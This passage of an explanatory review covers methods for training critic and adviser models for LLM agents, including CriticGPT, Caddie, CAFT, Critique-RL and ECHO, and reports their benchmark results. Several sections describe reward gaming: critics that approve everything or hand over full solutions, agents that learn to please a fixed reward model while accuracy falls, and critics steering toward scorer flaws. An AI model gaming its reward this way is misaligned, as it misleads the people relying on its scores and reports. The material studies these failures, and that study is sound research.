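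Bad interference can disrupt leading models too. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), simulated users made edits midway that conflicted with the task. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 coped on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long coding tasks, but did substantially worse on DeepSWE, another long-task benchmark. Deliberately conflicting edits are harsher than most mistaken advice, so this result shows only that such disruption is possible.

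Results from smaller models are therefore only a rough guide to the strongest ones. They suggest that for a strong agent on routine work, a vague warning is more likely to hurt than help, while a failing test or a checked fact is more likely to be worth the interruption. Correction can help more on tasks that even the best agents often fail, provided the critic can find something the agent missed.

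Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the critic, before deploying it. For an agent that fails 10% of the time, 100 tasks would contain about 90 successes and 10 failures. That is enough successes to measure the disruption rate fairly well, but too few failures to do the same for the recovery rate. The pilot could therefore reveal a harmful critic but could hardly confirm a small benefit. Running the agent alone a second time would also help, by showing how many tasks switch between success and failure by chance.

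## How is a critic trained to give useful advice?

During training, developers can reward a critic for writing critiques that people rate highly, for judging work correctly, or for helping an agent succeed. A critic that does well at one of these can do badly at another.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the parts of the code it suspects, and comments on each. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that ordinary answers made poor training material because many had no serious bug, and the contractors who rated critiques could struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint was right. The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the answers and describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic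 missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good critique should find. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings. Finally, it trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. CriticGPT wrote many critiques, and each update made those with high predicted rankings more likely. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

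The team compared CriticGPT with human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. CriticGPT had an advantage in the first test because it trained mostly on inserted bugs, and people had an advantage in the second because it included only mistakes that a person had already noticed.

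CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the human reviewers, though less often than ChatGPT. Longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's draft, often by deleting comments, caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones.

The team did not test whether the critiques led to better code. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data for ChatGPT, and wrote that a full test would be too expensive.

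### Judging correctly and helping the agent

Later experiments showed that a critic can become a much better judge without becoming more useful. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model, whose verdicts were all correct. It tested the critic on answers to problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Training raised the share of correct verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the original model revised its answers using the trained critic's critiques, it solved 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.5% using the untrained critic and 14.4% with no critic.

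The trained critic often said where an error was but gave only vague suggestions for fixing it. Its verdicts may also be less impressive than they look, because the model solved only 14.4% of the problems. If the test kept the model's own mix of right and wrong answers, a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right about 86% of the time.

Rewarding a critic only for the agent's revised answer can make the critic too cautious or too aggressive. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such rewards on grade-school maths problems. Two made the critic too cautious, so it protected correct answers but fixed few wrong ones. One of these two rewarded any correct final answer, so a critic could earn it on every question the agent had already got right by approving everything. The third reward gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for preserving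 a right one. This made the critic too aggressive, and it led the agent to abandon more correct answers.

Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the agent's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, it also earns a reward for the revised answer:

reward = (1 if the revised answer is correct, otherwise 0) + β × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0)

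Another penalty keeps the critic from drifting too far from the first-stage model. Suppose β is 0.2 and the agent's answer is wrong. The critic gets a reward of 1.2 if it rejects the answer and helps the agent fix it, 0.2 if it rejects the answer but its advice doesn't work, and 0 if it approves the answer and the answer stays the same. The paper gives β as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so the actual balance between the two goals is unclear.

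On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the results with a 3-billion-parameter agent and critic were:

| Critic | Agent's final accuracy | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – |
| Imitates example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The second stage alone, which combines the two rewards, scores within a point of the full method. On this test, combining the rewards seems to matter more than training in two stages, although the first stage added 2.8 points on another set of problems.

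The agent in these tests was also trained to revise its answers using critiques. An agent without that training might benefit less. When Xi and colleagues paired a 7-billion-parameter critic with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, the critic's verdicts were right 89.2% of the time on a 500-problem version of MATH, but the agent's accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%.

Tang and colleagues also combined the two goals. Their critic earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. If it had correctly rejected a wrong answer, it also earned a second reward equal to the share of revised answers that were correct. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised the Qwen model's AIME 2025 score after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%, and adding the second reward raised it to 21.2%. With a stronger reasoning model, the second reward added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on AIME 2024.

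A critic can have trouble convincing another model even of a correct verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic learned to classify a frozen model's answers reasonably well when it was rewarded for its own verdicts, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing a judge model of the correct verdict.

### How Caddie rewards advice

These critics comment on finished answers. An agent that searches the web or operates software needs advice partway through, when there may be no answer to judge yet. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., October 2026) introduced Caddie, which rewards advice based on what happens in the rest of the task. It doesn't need anyone to label individual steps or write example critiques.

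The agent is a frozen model, so training changes only the critic. The agent starts a task, and the harness pauses it at a random step, usually one of the first ten. The critic reads everything so far and writes 16 alternative critiques, each with an analysis and advice on what to do next. For each critique, the harness returns to the same point, adds the critique to the agent's context, and lets the agent continue to the end of the task. The reward for critique i is the average result of its continuations:

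Rᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢN) / N

Here N is the number of continuations for each critique, and each s is 1 if that continuation succeeded and 0 if it failed. The main experiments used N = 1, so the reward was simply 1 or 0. Training then compares the 16 critiques with one another using the group-normalised advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it applies the same advantage to every word of a critique.

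In an invented example, an agent has to name the country where the architect of a certain library was born. It has found the architect's name and is about to guess the country. Four of the 16 critiques tell it to look up the architect's birthplace first, and the agent then answers correctly. The other 12 critiques give vaguer advice, and the agent guesses wrong. The average reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The four useful critiques each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and the other 12 each get about −0.6. If all 16 critiques had led to the same result, there would be nothing to compare, so the training procedure would discard the group and sample another.

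With one continuation per critique, a bad critique sometimes earns a reward by luck, but this should matter less over thousands of groups. When the team used five continuations instead, progress was steadier but the final performance was similar, so they chose to use one, which needs less compute.

The advantage compares each critique with the other critiques, but not with giving no critique at all. Suppose the agent in the example would have found the country half the time without help. The critiques led to success only a quarter of the time, so on average they would do harm, yet the best four would still get a positive advantage. The team also tried comparing the agent's results after each critique with its results without one. That version improved quickly but later fell behind. They measured it on only 20 questions, so it is unclear which comparison works better.

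Caddie's critic doesn't learn when to stay silent, which affects how many good runs it disrupts. In the main tests, the agent decides when to ask for advice and can ask up to three times per task.

### Caddie's results

The team trained critics from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with another copy of the same model as the agent. They trained one critic on ALFWorld and two on MuSiQue, whose questions require linking two to four facts. In one version of MuSiQue, the agent searches 20 supplied passages, and in the other it searches Wikipedia. The table shows the small agent's success rates on new tasks:

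| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, untrained | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The untrained Qwen critic is the best baseline for measuring the effect of training, because only the critic's training differs. With supplied passages, training the critic doubled the agent's success rate, from 23.3% to 46.9%. The trained critic also beat Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a far larger model, in all three settings.

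Some of the gain on MuSiQue may come from simple advice, such as telling the agent to stop searching or to shorten its answer. The agent had only 8,192 tokens of context, which a long search could use up, and an answer counted only if it matched a reference answer almost exactly. The published results do not separate the effect of such advice from that of better research.

The critic trained on supplied passages also helped three larger agents that it had not trained with. It raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 28.4% to 41.6%, Qwen3.8-27B from 46.6% to 55.9%, and Kimi K3 from 38.6% to 51.0%. A critic that is much weaker than an agent overall can evidently still notice that the agent has skipped a step. On the Wikipedia version, Kimi K3 gained 6.2 points, but the other two gained less than one point each, well within the margin of error.

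Training the agent directly worked slightly better than adding a critic to the original agent. The small agent's success rate with supplied passages rose to 49.7% and then stopped improving. Adding the existing critic to this trained agent raised the rate to 51.7%, while adding a new critic trained alongside the agent raised it to 63.6%. The existing critic had learned to correct weaknesses that the agent's training had already partly fixed.

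### When advice makes the agent worse

A strong model can still give bad advice. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, an untrained Kimi K3 critic lowered Kimi K3's own success rate from 38.6% to 30.2%, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 46.6% to 41.1%. The same critic did raise the weakest agent's score by more than seven points.

Some of these losses occur because the critic advises the agent to keep checking after it has found the answer. In one example from Polezhaev and colleagues, the agent was working on a question from DeepDive, a set of hard web-search questions, and had already found the title of the paper it needed. An untrained Qwen critic advised it to check a co-author's affiliation, and the agent used up its remaining budget without giving a valid answer. When the trained critic advised it to answer, it succeeded.

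Trained critics can also lower an agent's score on unfamiliar tasks. The team tested both MuSiQue critics on DeepDive and on τ³, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The critic trained on Wikipedia searches raised the average score in all six combinations of agent and task, and raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the shop tasks from 50.3% to 58.1%. The critic trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on DeepDive from 48.8% to 44.5%.

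This drop of 4.3 points has a standard error of about 3.6, so it could be due to chance. It is also plausible that the critic had learned from the small agent's habits and gave the larger agent the wrong advice. On DeepDive, the small agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from advice on what to search for. The larger agent tended to keep searching after it had enough, and gained most from advice to stop and answer.

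The timing of advice also matters. In separate tests with supplied passages, the harness gave the small agent one critique at a fixed step. The agent succeeded 17.8% of the time when the critique came at step 3 and 30.9% of the time when it came at step 4. The team could explain some timing effects, such as those of advice that arrived after the agent had committed to a wrong database entry, but not all.

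### Advisor Models

An earlier method, Advisor Models, also rewards a small adviser for a frozen model's results. It treats the whole task as one unit, while Caddie compares different critiques at the same point in a task. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on tax calculations in which a model must apply long filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained adviser raised the stronger GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test included only 25 tax cases.

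To make advice useful, training must give the adviser knowledge that the agent lacks. One adviser was trained to help translate Kalamang, a language with very few written sources. Its advice raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8 on a 100-point measure of similarity to a reference translation. GPT-5, which already scored 46.2, gained only 1.6 points. On standard maths problems, where the agent already had the relevant knowledge, training an adviser didn't significantly improve results.

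### Critics that solve the task themselves

If the critic is rewarded when the agent succeeds, it can work out the answer itself and tell the agent to copy it. If good general advice leads to success 70% of the time, it earns an average reward of 0.7, while a complete, correct solution that the agent always copies earns 1. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on maths problems, the critic began supplying full solutions after a few hundred training steps.

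The agent may still score well, but the critic has then become a second problem-solver that can help only with tasks it can solve itself. A small critic of this kind would have little to offer a larger agent. Tasks that require searching or using tools make the shortcut harder, because the critic can't carry out the missing steps, but they don't rule it out. In the DeepDive example above, the trained critic's advice included the exact title to submit. In several customer-service examples, it named the function to call and the values to enter, even though the team's instructions for critics prohibited complete action sequences.

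Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, tried to prevent this in critics for coding agents. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write critiques limited to general guidance, such as pointing out that the agent was repeating a failed approach, and trained small critics to imitate them. One of these critics then wrote ten critiques at each point, a judge model picked the best and the worst, and further training made critiques like the best one more likely. The reward depended on the judge's opinion of the advice, not on whether the agent succeeded.

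Limiting the critic to general guidance greatly reduced how often agents copied its code. When Opus could suggest specific code, the agent took more than 30% of the lines in its final code change from Opus in 23 of 50 tasks. With general guidance only, this happened in 1 of 50. The researchers call this copying "backseat driving". On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-32B solved 8.8% of tasks alone, 26.8% with general guidance from Opus and 40.6% with detailed guidance, though in the last case Opus was doing much of the agent's work.

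A small critic can't write code as well as Opus, and it did slightly better when trained on general guidance than on detailed guidance. The difference was 1.2 points with one agent and 0.6 with another, which is weak evidence. Whether the critic was trained at all mattered much more. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20.4% to 16.8%, while the fully trained version raised it to 34.8%.

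Some of the gains didn't require training the critic. GLM-4.7-Flash, another agent, submitted a solution in only 36% of its runs without a critic. An untrained critic, combined with reminders to submit before the steps ran out, raised that to 70% and the share of tasks solved from 21.6% to 29.8%. Training the critic added another 6 points.

### Checking whether the faults are real

None of these rewards checks directly that the faults in a critique exist. A critic can reach the right verdict for an invented reason, and an agent can succeed after reading a false complaint. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek addressed the first problem when it trained a critic of mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, call the critic a verifier. It lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed.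 At first, the verifier's reward depended only on the format of its response and on how close its score was to an expert's:

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because one step lacks a justification. The verifier also gives it 0.5, but complains about a different step that is fine. The verifier still gets the full reward of 1.

The team's solution was meta-verification, in which another model checks the critique. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's critiques on whether the faults were real and justified the score. The team used these grades to train a meta-verifier, which then graded the critiques during the verifier's training. The new reward was a product:

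reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

The reward terms are multiplied, so the verifier in the example now gets no reward if the meta-verifier gives its false criticism a 0. If the terms were added, as in Critique-RL, the verifier could still earn part of the reward for its correct score.

The average grade of the verifier's critiques on proofs set aside for testing rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it, so the real improvement may be smaller. Meta-verification checks only that a criticism is true and supports the score, so it would not have fixed the vague but accurate advice that Tang and colleagues found.

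Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier examines each proof many times. The meta-verifier then assesses each critique that reports a problem several times, and a majority vote decides whether the critique is valid. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If none of the reported problems are confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the team found in quality checks that the labels agreed well with expert judgments.

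## Can critiques be used to train the acting agent?

An adviser helps an agent only at run time. If developers train the agent on critiques, it may make fewer mistakes and need less advice. Caddie, the method from Polezhaev and colleagues, trains a critic for a frozen agent. The methods below train the agent itself, and two of them also train the critic.

### Constitutional AI

An early version of the idea concerned chat answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to make an assistant harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They gave a model prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. After the model answered, they told it to point out what was harmful in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer. Each round used one of 16 written principles, picked at random. The team ran four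 rounds on each of about 183,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. (Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new examples.)

The team used the critiques only to get better answers and left them out of the training data. The critiques may not have mattered much, since large models did about as well when asked directly for a rewrite, though small models did worse. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its rewritten answers were generally less harmful than the originals.

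In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one. The team trained a preference model on these choices and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. This improved the assistant further, but the assistant was now learning to produce answers that another model scored highly.

### CAFT: learning to explain a mistake

Developers who have a stronger model often train a weaker agent, the student, to copy it. The student can copy the stronger model's complete runs, or it can learn the action the stronger model would have taken at each point where the student went wrong. Neither approach includes an explanation of why the student's own action was wrong. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that explanation in a method called Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT).

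The student first attempts each training task 16 times. An expert model then reviews every step of these runs. It has privileged information, such as the correct sequence of actions and the scoring criteria, and is instructed to pass a step when in doubt. For each mistake, it writes a critique and a corrected action.

In an invented example, an airline requires its agents to state any fee and get the customer's agreement before changing a booking. A customer asks to fly on Friday instead of Thursday, and the student changes the booking at once, which costs the customer $75. The expert labels this step a mistake and writes, "I changed the booking before telling the customer about the fee and getting their agreement." It also writes the message the student should have sent, which states the fee and asks whether to go ahead.

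This becomes one training example. The input is the whole conversation, including the premature change, followed by a fixed notice that a coach has flagged the last action as a mistake. The student learns to produce the target text, which is the critique followed by the corrected message. The corrected message shows what the student should have done instead of the premature change, not how to repair the damage. If the team trained on corrected actions alone, the input would stop just before the premature change and the target would be only the corrected message, so the student would never see its mistake.

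The expert writes in the first person, so the critique reads as the student's own reflection. On WebShop, the expert's instructions also forbid mentioning the target product and require it to justify each criticism by what the student could see on the screen. Otherwise the student might learn to cite facts that it won't have when it is deployed.

The training data also includes steps that the expert approved, at a tenth of the weight. Leaving these steps out lowered the success rate of one student, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, by about seven points. Zeng and colleagues think a student trained only on flagged mistakes gets worse at the ordinary steps that make up most of a task.

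Once training ends, the coach is gone. The agent works without a critic, and nothing prompts it to criticise itself.

### Critiques taught more than corrections

The team tested four students on two benchmarks: WebShop, and the airline and shop tasks of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. The expert was always Gemma 4 31B. The table gives success rates on new tasks:

| Benchmark and student | Before training | Corrected actions, mistake removed | CAFT (critiques and corrections) | Critiques only, mistake in view | Corrections only, mistake in view |
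|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 35.9% | 46.6% | 42.6% | 37.0% |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.7% | 52.1% | 53.2% | 49.3% |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 67.0% |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 54.6% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 55.9% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 59.2% | 62.6% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
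| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 59.6% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 57.9% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 31.6% | 58.9% | 54.8% | 37.1% |

CAFT beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Much of that average comes from Nemotron on WebShop, where the gap was 27.3 points. The other seven gaps average 5.6. The tests used only 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping requests, so a gap of two or three points in any one comparison could be chance, but the fact that CAFT did better in all eight is more convincing.

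Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone in every row, by 5.0 points on average, even though it never trained students to produce the corrected action. Showing the mistake without explaining it added only 1.3 points on average, so most of the benefit came from the explanation.

Zeng and colleagues leave open why learning to explain a mistake should help an agent avoid it. One plausible reason is that the critique usually implies the correction. A student that learns to write that the agent made a change "before telling the customer about the fee" also learns that it should mention the fee first. The critique also contains a rule that applies to every paid change, while the corrected message fits only one conversation.

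In two of the rows, Gemma 4 31B was both student and expert. It gained 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop from critiques of its own runs, so the expert doesn't have to be a stronger model. It does seem to need better information. Without the privileged information on τ²-Bench, the success rates of the three smaller students fell by 7.5 points on average, with a loss of 12.4 points for Gemma 4 E2B but only 2.6 for Nemotron. The two small Gemma students did worse than they had with only corrected actions from a fully informed expert. Replacing the detailed instructions with a short prompt caused a much smaller drop, about 2.7 points on average.

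Using an answer key is more defensible in training than in a test of a live critic, because the finished agent doesn't need the key. But somebody has to prepare reference solutions for the training tasks, which is feasible for airline bookings and much harder for tasks like open-ended research.

### Compared with copying the expert's runs

Copying the expert's complete runs gave mixed results. On WebShop, the three smaller students' success rates dropped to between 15% and 19%, well below their starting rates, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. They had evidently learned how the expert explores but not when it stops. On τ²-Bench, copying did slightly better than CAFT for the two small Gemma models and worse for Nemotron. An equal mix of expert runs and CAFT data beat either alone for the Gemma models, reaching 60.1% for Gemma 4 E4B.

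A second round of CAFT, with new runs and new critiques, raised all four students' WebShop scores by an average of 5.3 points. On τ²-Bench, it slightly raised the two small Gemma models' scores but lowered Gemma 4 31B's by 4.0 points and Nemotron's by 1.5.

CAFT may also be a good starting point for reinforcement learning. In a single experiment with Nemotron on τ²-Bench, the model that started reinforcement learning from the CAFT version scored about five points higher on new tasks than those that started from the original model or from a version trained to copy the expert's runs. The version trained to copy the expert earned a higher reward than the original during reinforcement learning, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.

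### Marking each search as good or bad

Critiques can be used as rewards, as well as text for the agent to imitate. Ordinary reinforcement learning for search agents gives every step of a run the same credit or blame, depending on the final answer, so it rewards pointless searches in successful runs and penalises useful ones in failed runs.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, use a frozen critic to separate the two. After a run has finished, the critic reads all of it together with the correct answer and marks each search "good" or "bad". Redundant and misleading searches count as bad. The good searches share one unit of credit equally, and the bad ones get nothing. The training signal for each search is then

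0.25 × its share of the credit + 0.75 × the result of the whole run

where the result is relative to other attempts at the same question. Suppose a run scores −0.5 because the other attempts did better, and the critic marks three of its four searches as good. Each good search gets 0.25 × ⅓ − 0.375, or about −0.29, and the bad one gets −0.375. The agent still learns to avoid that run, but it learns less strongly to avoid the useful searches in it.

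The agents were small Qwen2.5 models, each with a critic of the same size. On four sets of questions that require combining facts, the 7-billion-parameter agent answered an average of 35.3% correctly when trained without a critic, 36.6% with a critic that didn't see the correct answer, and 38.4% with the full method. The 3-billion-parameter agent improved from 31.0% without a critic to 34.3% with the full method. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, since training without the critic broke down after about 400 steps, while training with it could continue.

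Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger critic works better, but their results support this only for the smaller agent. With a 30-billion-parameter critic, the smaller agent's average rose to 36.5%, while the larger agent's slipped to 37.7%. In a check of 20 runs, the larger critic's ratings agreed with human ratings more closely than the smaller critic's did, and judging each search by its final answer agreed with them least.

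### Written evaluations that rewrite the action

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques in training as text, without converting them to numbers. A single model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. As the agent, it proposes an action. As the critic, it writes a short prediction of how the task will go after that action, then uses the prediction to evaluate the action. The model then rewrites the action based on the evaluation. Training then teaches the agent to produce the rewritten action without seeing any critique.

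Suppose a shop's agent is about to exchange an item without checking whether the order has arrived. The critic might predict that the system will reject the exchange and the customer will have to start again. The rewritten action would be to look up the order first, and the agent would be trained to produce that action.

The critic learns to predict from experience. After the agent acts and the result is known, the model writes a new prediction that takes the result into account, and training moves the earlier prediction towards the new one. Each update needs only one step of a run, so the method can reuse old data. A version that drew half of each training batch from stored runs performed about as well as one that used only fresh runs.

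The team trained agents on 2,500 shop scenarios from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. It then tested them on new shop tasks and on airline tasks, a category absent from training. The table compares the method with the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods in each case:

| Agent | Shop, standard | Shop, written critic | Airline, standard | Airline, written critic |
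|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 42% | 14% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% | 56% | 41% | 43% |

The gains were much smaller for the larger agent. On maths problems, the method did no better than the best alternative for either agent. Both agents answer these problems in a single step, so the critic can only predict whether the answer is right.

To test whether the rewriting matters, the team used the trained critic only to choose the best of several proposed actions. The smaller agent then succeeded on 29% of shop tasks, compared with 42% when the critic's text guided a rewrite. The critic's evaluations did not predict results especially well. They accounted for 33% of the variation in results on shop tasks, up from 18% before training, compared with 41% for a conventional critic that outputs only a number. As with the critics in the previous section, predictive accuracy did not correspond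 to usefulness.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's ability to predict plausible futures and improve its own actions. The method can fail on tasks that are too complex for the model.

### Training the critic and the agent together

As an agent improves, its mistakes change. Early in training it may use invalid commands, and later it may overlook one requirement in a long list. A critic that stays the same may keep giving feedback the agent no longer needs. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore introduce ECHO, a system that updates the agent and the critic at the same time.

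The agent attempts a task and receives a score from 0 to 1. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the agent tries again once with each. The agent's reward depends on how the new attempts score relative to one another. The critic's reward depends on the improvement over the first attempt:

critic's reward = ln((1.1 − first score) / (1.1 − new score))

Because of the logarithm, the critic earns more for improving an attempt that was already good. Raising the score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns it about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. A critique that makes the attempt worse earns a negative reward. When the team rewarded the simple difference in scores instead, the smaller agent's results fell by 3.8 points on average over two benchmarks.

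The average scores below cover WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory and a web-search task:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a critic | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| With a frozen critic | 69.5 | 73.0 |
| With a critic that trains alongside the agent | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Using the frozen critic was slightly worse than using no critic, mostly because of the science tasks, where it lowered the smaller agent's score by more than ten points. Li and colleagues attribute this to stale feedback. But a critic that is frozen throughout has also never learned to give useful advice on these tasks, and the comparison can't separate this effect from staleness. A better test would train a critic with the agent for half the run and then freeze it.

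The critiques changed as the theory predicts. A judge model classified 62% of critiques on WebShop as general advice early in training and 9% late in training, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Late in training, trying again with a critique raised the WebShop score by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.2 points for trying again without one, so most of the gain came from the critiques.

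### Learning to please the critic

An agent trained against a fixed critic can learn to score higher without doing the task any better. Bai and colleagues saw this when they trained for too long against their preference model. The assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. *Cooper* (2025) reports the same problem in a model trained on maths with a fixed reward model. After about 120 training steps, the model's reward jumped to nearly the maximum while its accuracy on test problems fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58%.

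CAFT avoids the most direct form of this risk because the student imitates a fixed set of critiques. It earns no reward from the expert and cannot try out behaviour until something fools the expert. It can still inherit the expert's blind spots. Zeng and colleagues let the expert correct trained agents during new tasks, and on WebShop it found fewer mistakes than it had before training. With this live help, Gemma 4 E2B's success rate was 72%, down from 80% before training, and the other two students' rates also fell. The same agents had improved a great deal when working alone, but the mistakes that remained were apparently ones this expert tended to miss. A developer who wants a critic for the finished agent would be wise to choose a different model from the one that trained it.

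CriticSearch rewards the agent based on a frozen critic's judgments. Zhang and colleagues argue that good-or-bad ratings are harder for the agent to exploit than detailed scores, though they didn't test this. Two other features of CriticSearch probably do more to prevent exploitation. The correct answer determines most of the training signal, and the good searches share a fixed amount of credit, so the agent gains nothing by adding searches that merely look useful.

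In Hong and colleagues' method, the critic that writes feedback keeps learning from real results, which should correct some of its errors. The method's weakness is that the agent learns rewritten actions that nobody has tried. If the critic recommends an action that sounds sensible but fails, the agent learns it first, and only later runs can correct the critic.

ECHO rewards its critic only when the agent's next attempt scores higher, not for advice that merely sounds good. But the agent and the critic both depend on the same scorer, and the critic is prompted to treat the official score as absolutely correct. If the scorer has a flaw, the critic can learn to point the agent towards it, a risk Li and colleagues acknowledge. Updating the critic keeps its advice current but doesn't fix the scorer.

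*ARCO* (2026) updates a critic and an agent on the same runs, and trains the critic's scores for individual steps to add up to the actual outcome. This discourages high scores throughout a failed run, although the critic can still credit the wrong steps.

A reliable check on the outcome, such as the correct answer or the final state of a booking, therefore seems to offer better protection than updating the critic. In the *Cooper* experiment, a fixed rule-based check also produced steady improvement. Most of the agent experiments above had such a check, so they provide little evidence about tasks where only another model judges success. On those tasks, developers could set aside some work for people to grade during training. If the critic's scores keep rising while the human grades do not, the agent is probably learning to get higher scores from the critic without doing better work.

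## Why do critics miss mistakes?

Critics miss some mistakes because they lack information. For example, an action may break a rule that the user never stated. But a critic with all the information it needs can still miss a mistake. It may be less capable than the agent and unable to follow the work, it may have the same blind spots as the agent, or it may judge work that resembles its own too leniently.

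The critic in the flight example could miss the mistake even if it had the airline's policy page. A weak critic can't work out which clause covers the traveller's ticket. A critic with the agent's blind spot misreads the clause just as the agent did. A lenient critic accepts the plan because it reads like something the critic would have written, though it would have caught the same error in a differently worded plan.

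These causes all look the same from outside, because in each case the critic approves a bad plan. OpenAI's code reviewer, for instance, did better on human-written code than on code from Codex, which uses the same underlying model. Leniency or a shared blind spot could explain this, but the bugs in Codex's code may simply be harder to find. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a stronger critic may still share the agent's blind spots, and a critic from another developer may be too weak to follow the work.

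### When the critic is weaker than the agent

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared how well language models could produce an answer, judge whether it was flawed, and explain the flaw. The main task was to summarise what a passage said about a topic. The team first rated single summaries. They then had each model write two summaries and kept the one it judged less flawed. Finally, they had the model criticise both summaries and kept the one whose critique a person considered less serious.

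Choosing a summary by judging or by explaining generally gave a better result than writing just one, so the models could recognise some flaws that they hadn't avoided. But judging worked better than explaining, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. A model could apparently detect that a summary was poor without being able to explain why. Saunders and colleagues also raise the possibility that it judged by the writer's style without noticing any specific flaw.

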